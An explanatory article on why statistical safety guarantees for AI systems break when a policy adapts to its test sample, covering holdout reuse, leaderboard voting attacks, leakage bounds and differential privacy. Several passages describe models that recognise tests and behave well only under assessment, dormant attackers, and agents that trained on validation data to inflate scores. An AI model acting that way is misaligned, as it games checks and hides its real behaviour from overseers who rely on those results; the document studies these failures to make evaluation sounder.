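# Why statistical safety guarantees break once the policy adapts to the sampler

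## What does a statistical safety guarantee assume?

A statistical safety guarantee is an upper limit on how often a system fails, calculated from a random sample of its behaviour. Drug companies follow a few thousand patients, and AI developers run a new model on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. Because neither can examine every case, both use probability theory to calculate a limit that covers the rest. The calculation assumes that the system does not depend on which cases were sampled. This condition is hard to meet for modern AI systems, because developers tune models against tests, release the version with the best score, and train on the verdicts of automated graders. Each of these practices makes the model depend on the sample. A model that can recognise a test raises a related problem.

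A *policy* is the system being examined, viewed as a rule that turns situations into outputs. A trained language model, for example, is a policy that turns prompts into text. A *check* is any test whose result someone uses to accept, reject, reward or penalise a policy or one of its outputs. The *sampler* is whatever supplies the randomness in the check. In the simplest case, it is the procedure that picks test items from a large pool. *Independence* means that neither the draw nor the policy carries information about the other. A laboratory can ensure this by finishing the model before drawing the items from a source that nobody used in building it.

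### Two bounds

Suppose a developer draws 300 prompts independently from the stream of requests that users will send, and the model handles all of them without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, and all 300 pass with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 0.049 at p = 1%. A model that fails at least 1% of the time therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is very nearly 1%.

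Statisticians shorten the calculation to 3/n and call it the rule of three. It is routine in medicine, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff use it, under regulatory requirements, for side effects that no trial participant had. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety benchmarks and finds that requiring 299 straight harmless answers keeps the chance of falsely certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for this test. But for a harm rate of one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 prompts, all answered harmlessly.

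When some failures do occur, a more general tool is Hoeffding's inequality. For a policy fixed before the draw, and n independent items,

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²),

where "measured" is the share of failures in the sample, "true" is the failure rate in the population from which the items come, and ε is the margin of error. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05 the exponent is −5 and the right-hand side is about 0.013. So at most 1.3% of samples of that size mislead by more than five percentage points. Precision is expensive. By the figures of Zhu (2019), in *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes, the one-sided margin at 95% confidence is 0.12 for 100 items, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. The inequality holds whatever the true rate is, and it pays for this with crudeness when failures are rare: for 300 clean trials it gives an upper limit of 7%, where the direct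 calculation gives 1%.

In both bounds, the policy's failure rate is fixed and only the sampler's draw of items is random. The "95%" is therefore how often the procedure gives a correct limit over many draws, not the probability that this particular model is safe.

More elaborate guarantees rely on the same assumption. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) bounds the chance that the next session with an AI agent will show a kind of failure that no tester has yet seen. The bound holds at every step of testing simultaneously, so a developer can check it after each session and stop as soon as it is low enough. On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, reaching a bound of 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. However, the developer is free to choose only when to stop. The proof relies on the fact that the chance of a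 new kind of failure can only shrink as testers see more kinds, and retraining the model partway through could increase that chance.

### The order of the quantifiers

Two statements sound alike and differ enormously.

- For each policy fixed beforehand, most samples are representative.
- For most samples, every policy is measured correctly.

Hoeffding's inequality proves a guarantee for a policy fixed before the sample is drawn. A developer who chooses a policy after seeing the sample, or anything computed from it, needs a guarantee that holds for every policy at once.

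Suppose there are 100 policies and 100 equally likely samples, and each sample gives a badly wrong measurement of exactly one policy, a different one for each sample. For any policy chosen before the sample is drawn, the check is right 99% of the time. But someone who sees the sample before choosing can pick the policy it mismeasures every time.

The extreme case is a policy that has memorised the test. It compares each prompt with the 300 test items and gives a safe answer if it finds a match and a harmful one otherwise. It never fails on the test, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate, but its true failure rate is nearly 100% because the 300 items are a tiny fraction of what users might ask. Such a policy exists for every possible sample, so no sample is representative for all policies.

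Hoeffding's inequality still holds in this example. If the policy that memorised yesterday's items is tested on 300 items drawn today, it fails nearly all of them, and the test measures its failure rate correctly. Yesterday's sample, on which the policy looks safe, is one out of an immense number of possible samples, and the inequality allows for such rare exceptions. The mistake is in applying the theorem to the memorised test. The proof treats the n results as independent tosses of one coin whose bias is the true failure rate, but when the policy is built from the sample, each result is certain before the test begins. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) attributes the error to a substitution, in which an analyst takes a guarantee that holds for every fixed value of some input and applies it to a value computed from the same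 data.

A *uniform guarantee* proves the statement for every policy in a limited class at once, but it gives a looser limit on the error rate. Each policy has its own set of unlucky samples, and the chance of drawing a sample that is unlucky for at least one of N policies is at most N times the chance for one. Zhu illustrates this with American elections. Suppose someone searches 3,100 counties and finds one that voted for the winner in all 56 presidential elections. If the elections are treated as independent draws, the 95% limit on that county's future error rate is 31%. It would have been 16% if the county had been chosen before anyone looked at the record.

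As Dwork and colleagues note, if the sample is large enough to cover the whole class, it doesn't matter whether the analyst chooses adaptively. Few classes of practical interest are small enough for this. The required sample grows with the logarithm of N, which is manageable for counties but not for language models. If every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters counts as a separate policy, a margin of five percentage points takes about 2.2 trillion test items. More refined ways of measuring a class require fewer items than this raw count, but none can help with a class that contains a memoriser for every sample.

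### Four places where randomness enters

The familiar sampler is the one that selects test items. A developer who monitors a system in use relies on another, which selects the moments to inspect. Reading a random one in a thousand conversations gives a sound estimate of how the system behaves in the rest, as long as it behaves the same whether or not anyone is reading.

Some verifiers (checks that score outputs as correct or acceptable) also make random choices. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives a simple example of how a randomised method depends on such choices. To estimate the squared length of a long list of numbers without storing it, an algorithm multiplies each number by a random sign, adds up the results and squares the sum. For any list chosen without knowledge of the signs, the estimate is right on average. Now take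 a list of 100 entries, each +1 or −1, whose true squared length is 100. If all its signs match the algorithm's signs, the estimate is 10,000. If exactly half of them match, it is zero. Both estimates are wrong because the list and the algorithm's signs are no longer independent, not because the algorithm has a bug.

The least obvious sampler is a classifier's training data. A lie detector for language models or a learned grader of answers, for example, is trained on a random draw of labelled examples, and a different draw would have given it different mistakes. This is a *frozen draw*, which is made once and then kept, so after training the classifier's errors form a fixed function that a policy can learn. A *fresh draw*, by contrast, is made after the policy or the output is settled and is independent of it. Low error on held-out data offers little protection against a policy that learns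 the classifier's errors. *Beyond the training set*, a 2023 paper on design by optimisation, shows a learned scorer that was accurate on randomly held-out examples but badly wrong on inputs an optimiser found by seeking high scores. The same problem arises when developers train a language model against a learned verifier.

### How a policy comes to depend on the sampler

*Adaptation* is any dependence of the policy on what the sampler draws or how it tends to draw. Feedback is one way this dependence arises. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how it begins in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit a model, see its score on a hidden test set and submit again. Once a team changes its model because of a score, the new model depends on the hidden items, even though nobody on the team has seen them. The dependence grows as the same sample is reused.

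Selection can inflate a score even when no policy changes. Abu-Mostafa points out in a lecture on learning theory that a fair coin tossed ten times has about a one in a thousand chance of landing heads every time. If a thousand fair coins are tossed ten times each, the chance that at least one lands heads every time exceeds 60%, though that coin is as fair as the rest. When the model with the highest test score is selected from many, its score overstates its quality in the same way. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the gap that arises when benchmark items help decide which prompt or program a team reports the "winner's curse".

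A policy can anticipate a check without knowing which items will be drawn. It may respond to some sign that a check is under way, such as an artificial-looking prompt, a sandboxed computer, or the period before a certificate is issued. Such a policy can be independent of which items came up, and the bound then holds for situations that carry the sign. The bound gives no limit for situations without the sign, so a valid result during assessment is compatible with any amount of trouble afterwards. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves this for an attacker who lies dormant until certification.

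None of this requires intent. The coin example involved none, and a competitor who reacts to a score is usually just trying to build a better model. Woodruff and Zhou mention an optimisation procedure that calls the same randomised subroutine at many successive steps, so that its later inputs depend on the subroutine's earlier random choices. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that frontier language models, writing programs in a search loop under pressure to score well, fitted the code to the particular benchmark although nobody had framed the task adversarially. Even anticipation can arise without intent. If training penalises bad outputs only where some cue is present, it can produce a policy that behaves well when it sees the cue and is unconstrained otherwise. Independence is lost whether or not there is a deliberate opponent, though such an opponent will probably find worse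 failures and find them sooner.

### Adaptation is not ordinary distribution shift

Guarantees also fail under distribution shift, a more familiar problem in which the world changes for reasons unrelated to the check. For example, a developer tests a model on last spring's requests, and by autumn users are asking for other things. The sample is out of date but still independent of the policy, and the developer can still use the old results if they know how the mix of requests has changed. Li and colleagues weight each new failure by how common its task is in deployment relative to testing. If a category makes up 10% of the test and 40% of real use, a failure in it counts four times. The method works only if the ratios are known and bounded. If the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, past draws carry no information about future ones, and Li and colleagues call the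 problem hopeless.

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two situations with an example from protein engineering. An engineer measures some proteins, trains a model to predict their quality, and uses the model to propose a new protein that should be better than any of them. In standard covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, the new cases differ from the old ones but are independent of them. The engineer's new protein depends on the old data, because she would have proposed something else if the measurements had come out differently. The paper calls this feedback covariate shift and shows that valid error limits are still possible if one can calculate how likely the design procedure would have been to propose each protein from slightly altered data. An engineer with a simple, explicit procedure may be able to do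 that, but nobody has such a formula for a language model at the end of a long training run.

Ordinary shift can make a measured failure rate too high or too low, whereas optimising against a check pushes the policy towards whatever the check overrates. New data corrects for ordinary shift until conditions change again. When the policy is adapting, a new sample gives a sound measurement of the policy as it was when the sample was drawn. Once the developer uses the result to change the policy, the policy again depends on the sample.

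## What goes wrong when one test sample is used again and again?

New test items cost time and money, so developers usually measure many versions of a system on the same sample. David Freedman demonstrated the resulting problem in 1983 by simulating a study in which none of the candidate variables had any connection with the outcome. He kept the variables that looked statistically significant on their own, then fitted a regression to them using the same data. As Dwork and colleagues recount, the procedure found significant relationships that did not exist, a result known as Freedman's paradox. The significance test in the second step assumes that the analyst chose the variables without looking at the data, but Freedman had used that data to choose them.

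Holding back data for testing may not help if the analyst uses it more than once. Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 rows of noise, each with 10,000 attributes and a coin-flip label, and split them into equal training and holdout sets. Their simulated analyst selected attributes whose correlation with the label exceeded a minimum strength and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier can be expected to predict coin flips more than 50% of the time, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had already used that set to select the attributes.

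### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The same researchers set out a general model of the problem in a companion paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). A mechanism holds a hidden sample of n points, drawn independently from a population. An analyst, who never sees the points, submits functions that give every possible point a number between 0 and 1, and asks for each function's average over the population. A policy's failure rate is such an average, since the function can be 1 on prompts where the policy fails and 0 elsewhere. The mechanism returns an estimate, and the simplest mechanism, which most leaderboards use, returns the average over the sample. The analyst may use every earlier estimate in choosing the next function, and the mechanism succeeds if all its estimates fall within a set margin of the population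 averages.

If the analyst writes down all k questions before anyone draws the sample, a uniform guarantee covers them all at once. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take it as their starting point:

P(some reply is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2nε²).

An analyst who chooses each question based on earlier answers could keep the statistical guarantee valid by collecting a new sample for every question, but the data needed would then grow in proportion to the number of questions, k, rather than to log k.

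### A vote among random guessers

Suppose the sample has n = 1,000 points, each labeled 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. The analyst creates k = 400 rules, each assigning a random 0 or 1 to every possible point, and queries the mechanism for each rule's accuracy. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The analyst flips the answers of every rule that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 400.

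We can measure how well the vote does on the sample by counting each right answer as +1 and each wrong one as −1. A guesser's total over n points is usually a little above or below zero, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is √(2n/π), or about 25 when n is 1,000. After the reversals, every total is positive or zero, so a guesser's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by an average of √(2/(πn)) per point. When n is 1,000, this lead is 0.025, which means that a guesser is right at a sampled point 51.3% of the time.

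That is a tiny advantage, but all 400 guessers have it. At any one sampled point, the votes for the right label lead by 400 × 0.025, or about 10, on average. The standard deviation of the lead is √400 = 20. The right label therefore wins whenever chance does not push the lead down by more than half a standard deviation, and in general

score of the vote on the sample ≈ Φ(√(2k/πn)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than x standard deviations above its mean. For k = 400 and n = 1,000 this comes to Φ(0.505), or 69%. On new points the vote is right 50% of the time, because the reversals reflect accidents of the sample. With 4,000 guessers, the score on the sample would be 94% and the true accuracy still 50%.

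The first 400 replies were all sound. Setting the failure probability to 5% in the bound for questions fixed in advance gives ε = 0.07, so with 95% confidence every guesser's score lies within about seven points of the truth. The reply to question 401 was off by 19 points. The analyst could not have listed that question beforehand, because the earlier replies determined which guessers to reverse. There were 2⁴⁰⁰ possible votes, and a bound that covers all of them has a margin of 37 points.

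A single adaptive step is enough to cause this. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reviews theory showing that the worst error for sample averages grows as √(log k/n) when the analyst fixes all k questions in advance, but as √(k/n) once there is a second round of questions. An ordinary piece of modelling can have the same effect as the guessers. Dwork and colleagues consider an analyst who finds the direction in which each of d attributes leans in the sample and then adds up the attributes with those signs. When the attributes are pure noise, the model's apparent strength is √(2d/πn), the same expression as in the vote.

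Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on the scoring rule of Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction competitions. They used a version of the vote that discards the low scorers instead of reversing them. The public leaderboard was based on 4,000 of the 12,000 labels. The final vote scored much higher on the leaderboard than on the other 8,000 labels, where it remained at chance. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but that didn't prevent the attack, which only needs scores accurate to about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for n = 4,000.

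### Why the limit is about n² questions

The vote defeats a mechanism that replies with plain sample averages. Mechanisms that add random noise to their replies do much better, and Dwork and colleagues proved that one of them can accurately answer roughly n² adaptive questions. Hardt and Ullman (2014) showed in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no efficient mechanism can guarantee accurate replies to much more than n³ questions. Steinke and Ullman (2015) lowered this limit to the order of n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, which is about what adding noise achieves.

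In both proofs, the analyst identifies the points in the hidden sample using a tool that cryptographers developed to trace pirated films. A company gives each customer a copy with a different pattern of hidden marks. Several customers may splice their copies into a pirate version, but wherever all their copies carry the same mark, the pirate version carries it too. A *fingerprinting code* is a set of marks designed so that the company can identify at least one of the pirates from the spliced film.

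With a test sample, the possible data points correspond to the customers, the n sampled points to the pirates, and the mechanism's replies to the spliced film. For each question, the analyst gives every possible point a random mark of 0 or 1 and asks for the average mark in the population. Because the share of 1s changes from question to question, the mechanism's reply has to be based on its sample, which biases the reply towards the marks of the sampled points. The analyst keeps a running total for every possible point, which rises when the reply agrees with that point's mark and falls when it disagrees.

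A rough calculation shows where n² comes from. A point outside the sample agrees with the replies only by chance, so after ℓ questions its net agreement is typically about √ℓ away from zero. The n sampled points share the influence on each reply, so each one's net agreement grows by about 1/n per question, or ℓ/n in total. This stands out from the chance variation of √ℓ once ℓ is larger than about n².

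Once the analyst identifies a point, they leave it out of later questions, so the mechanism can no longer use it. When only a handful of unidentified points remain, the mechanism has almost no data left and its answers become badly wrong. Hardt and Ullman's attack uses about n² questions to identify each point, or n³ for the whole sample. Steinke and Ullman use interactive codes, which work like a broadcaster that traces pirates while a television series is still running and cancels each one's subscription on discovery. Their attack recovers nearly the whole sample with a total of order n² questions, or about a million for a sample of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

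The proofs assume that the mechanism has limited computing power. If it could decode the marks of points outside its sample, it could compute the population average without using the sample. The analyst encrypts each question so that the mechanism can decode only the marks of the points it holds. This works only if the mechanism is too slow to break the encryption, whose security rests on the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Dwork and colleagues describe a much slower mechanism that can answer a number of questions nearly exponential in n.

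The number of possible points also matters. If each point consists of d yes/no attributes, there are 2^d possible points. When n is much larger than 2^d, the sample contains nearly every kind of point in the right proportion, so its answer to any question is close to the true one. The limit applies to efficient mechanisms once 2^d grows faster than any fixed power of n, a condition that Hardt and Ullman call mild. With about n² attributes per point, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even for a mechanism with unlimited computing power. It takes few attributes to leave the safe region, since 30 already allow a billion combinations, and a written prompt has far more than 30.

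### Real analysts are not worst-case opponents

The analyst in these proofs knows the population, chooses questions to expose the sample and never tries to build a good model. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every analyst, but they do not predict what happens when people reuse a benchmark in good faith. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues thought that Kaggle's competitions showed clear evidence of overfitting, because scores on the reused test set often exceeded those on the final, unused one. Larger studies were more reassuring. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports that Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred of these competitions in 2019 and found little substantial overfitting.

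Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this more directly in 2018 and 2019. They followed the original collection procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the models kept nearly the same order. The apparent progress largely persisted on the new images, whereas it should have disappeared if years of reuse had merely fitted models to the old ones. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

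Several explanations for this have support. Competing models make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions are equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent queries of the test sample. A voting attack also gains less when there are many possible labels than when there are only two. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best and ignore the small fluctuations that a voting attack depends on.

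Bertran and colleagues propose that successful strategies are short. They had Claude-based AI agents develop models for eight tasks while consulting the same validation set up to several hundred times. Scores on a holdout set the agents never saw tracked the validation scores. A second agent then compressed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a new agent with no access to the validation set tried to reproduce it. At 38 of 41 points where an original agent had reached a new best score, the new agent came within 5% of that score or beat it. A prompt that short can specify an architecture and a few training settings, but it is too short to encode the chance details of thousands of validation examples.

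Fregonara and colleagues measured a milder kind of reuse. They trained 36,000 models and compared choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, by score on a validation set with choosing them by score on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the test score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small paraphrase-detection task. The top-ranked model never changed. In 48% of CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same settings, so there was no gain. Each run's 30 candidate settings were drawn at random, regardless of earlier scores, so the only adaptive step was picking the winner. The small gains suggest that selecting from a short list inflates scores only slightly, but they give little information about a search in which each attempt builds on the last, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge.

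The older findings come mostly from leaderboards with a single score, but current language models are scored on many tasks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this difference matters. With one score, few submissions set a new record, so a leaderboard that announces only records reveals little about its sample. With many scores, and users who weight them differently, a large share of submissions can be the best by some criterion. In the worst case, the full n² limit returns even if the number of criteria grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

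Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real language-model benchmarks, using archived answers. They created up to 32,768 random rules, each deciding which of two existing models should answer each prompt, and combined the rules by majority vote, much as in the coin-flip example. One version of the leaderboard published a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. With this version, the final combination ranked first on the reused items in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard announced only new records in the overall score, the combination ranked first in 49% of trials on average, ranging from under 1% to 76% depending on the benchmark. It never ranked first on the held-out items. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development, and nobody has yet repeated the 2019 studies for benchmarks with many scores.

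### Does the reassurance extend to training?

When a developer trains a policy against a check, an optimisation algorithm takes the place of the human analyst. Gradient-based training adjusts all of the policy's parameters a little at each step, in the direction that improves the score. This differs from how human researchers work in nearly every respect that explains why benchmarks have held up well under repeated use. A run that scores 1,000 outputs at each of 1,000 steps receives a million scores, and small differences that a researcher would ignore affect the next step. The resulting policy may have billions of parameters, whose values need not have a short description.

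Fregonara and colleagues gained between 0.1 and 1.5 points by choosing settings on the test set. When they trained the same architectures directly on the test items as a control, accuracy on those items rose to between 98.9% and 100%. Models can also be trained on test items by accident. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, reports that 38.2% of the benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks or from human exams, which makes it more likely that the items were already in a model's training text.

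In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, often because the agent had trained its model on the validation examples. New agents working from a 128-token summary could not reproduce these gains. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy, in some tasks by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels that reward memorisation, so 38 in 102 is not an estimate of how often agents would cheat unprompted.

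Gradient descent also falls short of the worst case, because each step depends mainly on the current parameters and isn't chosen to identify the sample. In 2019, Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt proposed a model of such "natural analysts", which fall between an analyst whose questions are fixed in advance and a fully adversarial one. The model covers some forms of gradient descent. How far a given training run falls short of the worst case therefore has to be measured by experiment.

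Training against a verifier also differs from training on test items because the developer can supply new prompts at every step, so the policy has no fixed set to memorise. But the verifier stays the same, and if it is a learned classifier, its errors are a random draw that stays fixed during training. The argument from short descriptions gives no protection against these errors. Fitting the accidents of 1,000 test items takes a lot of information, but a habit that the verifier wrongly rewards, such as stating every answer very confidently, may take only one sentence to describe and earn the same undeserved reward on every new prompt.

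## How much may leak from a test sample before its guarantee fails?

A test sample's guarantee weakens with the amount of information about the sample that has reached the policy, so a limit on the total leak also limits how misleading the next score can be. The leak can be small, since a pass/fail verdict on a finished policy carries at most one bit, however many test items went into it. A sample can therefore still be useful after a developer has acted on a score.

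### Counting the possible messages

Suppose k bits about the sample have reached the developer, who has then received one of at most 2^k possible messages. For each message there is one policy that the developer would build in response. Someone who knew the developer's habits could therefore list all these policies, at most 2^k of them, before anyone drew the sample. Each policy on the list has a small chance β of meeting an unlucky sample, one that mismeasures it by more than the margin. The policy that the developer actually builds is on the list, so the uniform guarantee for a class of 2^k policies covers it:

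P(the sample mismeasures the final policy) ≤ 2^k · β.

Dwork and colleagues prove this description-length bound in a few lines. If everything else that shaped the policy was independent of the sample, k leaked bits can lead to at most 2^k different policies. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the policy's size, whereas counting every setting of a billion parameters gave a requirement of 2.2 trillion test items.

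With n = 10,000 items and a margin of ε = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of failure by β = 2·exp(−50), or about 4·10⁻²². Fifty leaked bits multiply this bound by about 10¹⁵, which is still only about 4·10⁻⁷. Every further bit doubles it. At about 71 bits the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

How quickly a developer uses up 71 bits depends on the form of the feedback. An exact score on 10,000 items has 10,001 possible values, or 13.3 bits. After five such scores the bound is 4%, and a sixth takes it above 100%. If the scores are rounded to whole percentages, the bound reaches 4% after ten. If the developer sees only pass/fail verdicts, the bound is 3% after 66.

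Answers that everyone expected leak much less information. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, an algorithm that answers yes/no questions about the hidden sample and stops after a set number of alarms. The positions of those few alarms determine the whole transcript of replies. A thousand questions with at most five alarms allow about 8·10¹² transcripts, which is 43 bits rather than 1,000.

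Reinforcement learning can exceed the leakage limit in a single step. Suppose a training run reads 256 pass/fail rewards per step from a check that depends on a frozen hidden sample of 10,000 items. Each step can leak up to 256 bits, more than three times the amount at which the bound no longer guarantees anything. To keep a five-point margin with 95% confidence, the hidden sample would need about 36,000 items for one step and 35 million for a thousand steps.

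The guarantee may still hold when the bound is empty, because the derivation allows for the worst case, in which every message leads to a policy with its own separate set of unlucky samples. In a real run, many rewards reflect only whether the output was good, and would have been the same with a different hidden sample. If at most three of the 256 rewards in each step differ from what one could predict without the sample, there are about 2.8 million possible messages per step, and three steps fit within the limit.

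A deliberate attacker, however, needs few bits beyond the limit to break the guarantee. The voting attack described earlier uses one bit about each random guesser: whether it scored above 50% on the hidden sample. With 10,000 sampled points, about 250 such bits push the vote's score five percentage points above its true accuracy, and a single training step can leak that many. Whether a given run goes wrong depends on what the leaked bits reveal, so it can't be determined from the number of bits alone.

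### Limiting the influence of each item

A long message can be harmless if no single test item has much influence on it. Differential privacy, a condition that computer scientists devised to protect people whose records are in a database, makes this precise. A randomised procedure M is (η, δ)-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one item and any set E of possible outputs,

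P(M(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^η · P(M(S′) ∈ E) + δ.

Most authors write ε for η, but here ε is the margin of error. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0, replacing one test item with another changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 1% of its value. The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. Changing one item moves an average over n items by at most 1/n, so noise with a typical size of 1/(ηn) hides the change.

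Anything computed from a private output, without further access to the sample, is also private. This includes the next question, the next model and the final policy, so nobody has to predict how the developer will react. With repeated use, the simplest bound on the privacy loss adds up the parameters of successive answers. If one accepts a small δ, a finer bound grows only with the square root of the number of answers, which is why a sample can support about n² noisy answers.

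Dwork and colleagues proved that when a developer chooses a policy through a private procedure, the test results are almost as reliable as if the developer had drawn the sample after choosing the policy. Suppose the guarantee would fail with probability β on a fresh sample of n items. When δ = 0 and the privacy parameter η is at most √(ln(1/β)/2n), that probability rises to no more than 3√β. With 10,000 items and a five-point margin, η can be just under 0.05, and the chance of failure is at most 6·10⁻¹¹, however many bits the output contains.

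Privacy makes the answers less accurate. If ten answers share that η equally, each needs noise of about two percentage points, and if a hundred share it, each needs about twenty. If we simply add the parameters, a sample of 10,000 supports only about ten useful answers, no more than the ten rounded scores that the description-length bound allows. Privacy does better than that bound with larger samples and the finer calculation.

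### Worst-case leaks and average leaks

Short messages and private ones protect a sample for different reasons. A private output may be very long, while a message of one bit can violate privacy by disclosing whether a particular item is in the sample. Dwork and colleagues introduced a measure, max-information, that covers both cases. The max-information between a sample S and an output Y is the smallest k for which

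P(S = s | Y = y) ≤ 2^k · P(S = s)

for every possible sample s and output y. Seeing the output then makes no sample more than 2^k times as likely as it was before, and a failure chance of β again becomes at most 2^k·β. An approximate version disregards a small probability of exceptions and adds that probability to the bound.

A message of k bits has an approximate max-information slightly above k. A private procedure with η = 0.01, applied to 10,000 independent items, has at most 4.6 bits if we ignore exceptions with a probability of one in a million. Max-information also adds up over steps, even when each step depends on earlier results. A developer can therefore use private answers in one part of a project and short reports in another, and add their max-information to get a single total.

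*Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) applies the measure to significance tests that an analyst chose after seeing the data. When there is no real effect, a leak of k bits can make a small p-value up to 2^k times as likely. After a leak of 4.6 bits, a result would therefore need a p-value of about 0.002 or less to count as significant at the 5% level.

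Max-information takes the worst case over all outputs, whereas mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, takes an average. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who could report many different statistics and picks one after looking at the data. If each statistic is an average over n independent items, then

|average of (reported value − true value)| ≤ σ·√(2I/n).

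Here I is the mutual information, in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), between the analyst's choice and the measured values of all the candidates. The parameter σ bounds how widely a single item can vary, and is at most 1/2 for pass/fail items.

This bound weakens gradually as more bits leak. If one training step leaks 256 bits about a sample of 10,000, the score is inflated by at most 9.4 points on average. The description-length bound gives no limit in this case. After 28 such steps, the limit rises to 50 points. For the 400 random guessers and their sample of 1,000, the limit is 37 points, about twice the actual inflation of 19.

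The bound's main attraction is that I depends on the actual data and what the analyst does with them. When an analyst picks the best of many candidates that are all pure noise, the choice depends entirely on the noise, and the bound comes close to the true bias as the number of candidates grows. When one candidate is clearly better than the rest, almost any sample would lead to the same choice, so both I and the bias are small. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, one of which had a real effect, and the bias shrank as that effect grew. Even heavy use of the data can leave the result unbiased. For example, an analyst can pick the variable with the largest sample variance and report its mean without bias if the data are normally distributed, because the sample variance then carries no information about the sample mean.

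To use the bound, someone has to estimate I. Russo and Zou did so for a regression method by resampling the data and repeating the selection many times. For a language model, that would mean repeating the training run.

The average leak can also be small when rare leaks are very large. Dwork and colleagues point out that with a mutual information of k bits, the failure chance can be as high as k/(2·log₂(1/β)). In the example with 10,000 items, an average leak of ten bits allows a failure chance of 7%, because the procedure may usually disclose nothing and occasionally everything. If the max-information is ten bits, the failure chance is at most 4·10⁻¹⁹. An assessor who needs to exclude rare failures therefore cannot rely on mutual information alone.

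### A holdout set that tolerates reuse

Thresholdout is the best-known algorithm that Dwork and colleagues built on these ideas. It lets an analyst use a holdout set only indirectly. The analyst can see all of a separate training set and submits functions for Thresholdout to evaluate, such as one that equals 1 wherever a model is right and 0 elsewhere.

1. Before the first question, the algorithm adds random noise to a threshold T, for example 0.04.
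2. For each question, it computes the function's average on the training set and on the holdout set. It compares the gap between them with the noisy threshold, to which it adds fresh noise each time.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst could have computed that number alone, and learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the holdout average plus noise, deducts one from a budget B and draws new noise for the threshold. Once the budget is gone, it refuses further questions.

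The noise makes the whole exchange differentially private, and only answers that reveal overfitting use up the budget B. The required holdout size n grows with the logarithm of the total number of questions, so an analyst who seldom overfits can ask a number of questions exponential in n, as long as B stays well below n².

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on the coin-flip data described earlier, where a worthless classifier had appeared over 63% accurate on an ordinary holdout set of 10,000 rows. With the same selection procedure and T = 0.04, Thresholdout gave valid estimates of the classifier's accuracy over 100 runs.

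When the data are pure noise, an attribute's measured correlation with the label varies by about 0.01 from sample to sample, so the training and holdout values typically differ by about 0.014. The threshold of 0.04 is nearly three times that, so for almost every attribute the analyst received only the training value and could not select the attributes that happened to do well on the holdout set. The classifier still overfitted the training data, but the holdout set revealed the overfitting.

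In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection with the label. The analyst still found a good classifier, so the protection did not hide such patterns. But it makes reported accuracies less precise, with errors of up to 0.04 whenever the two sets agree to within the threshold.

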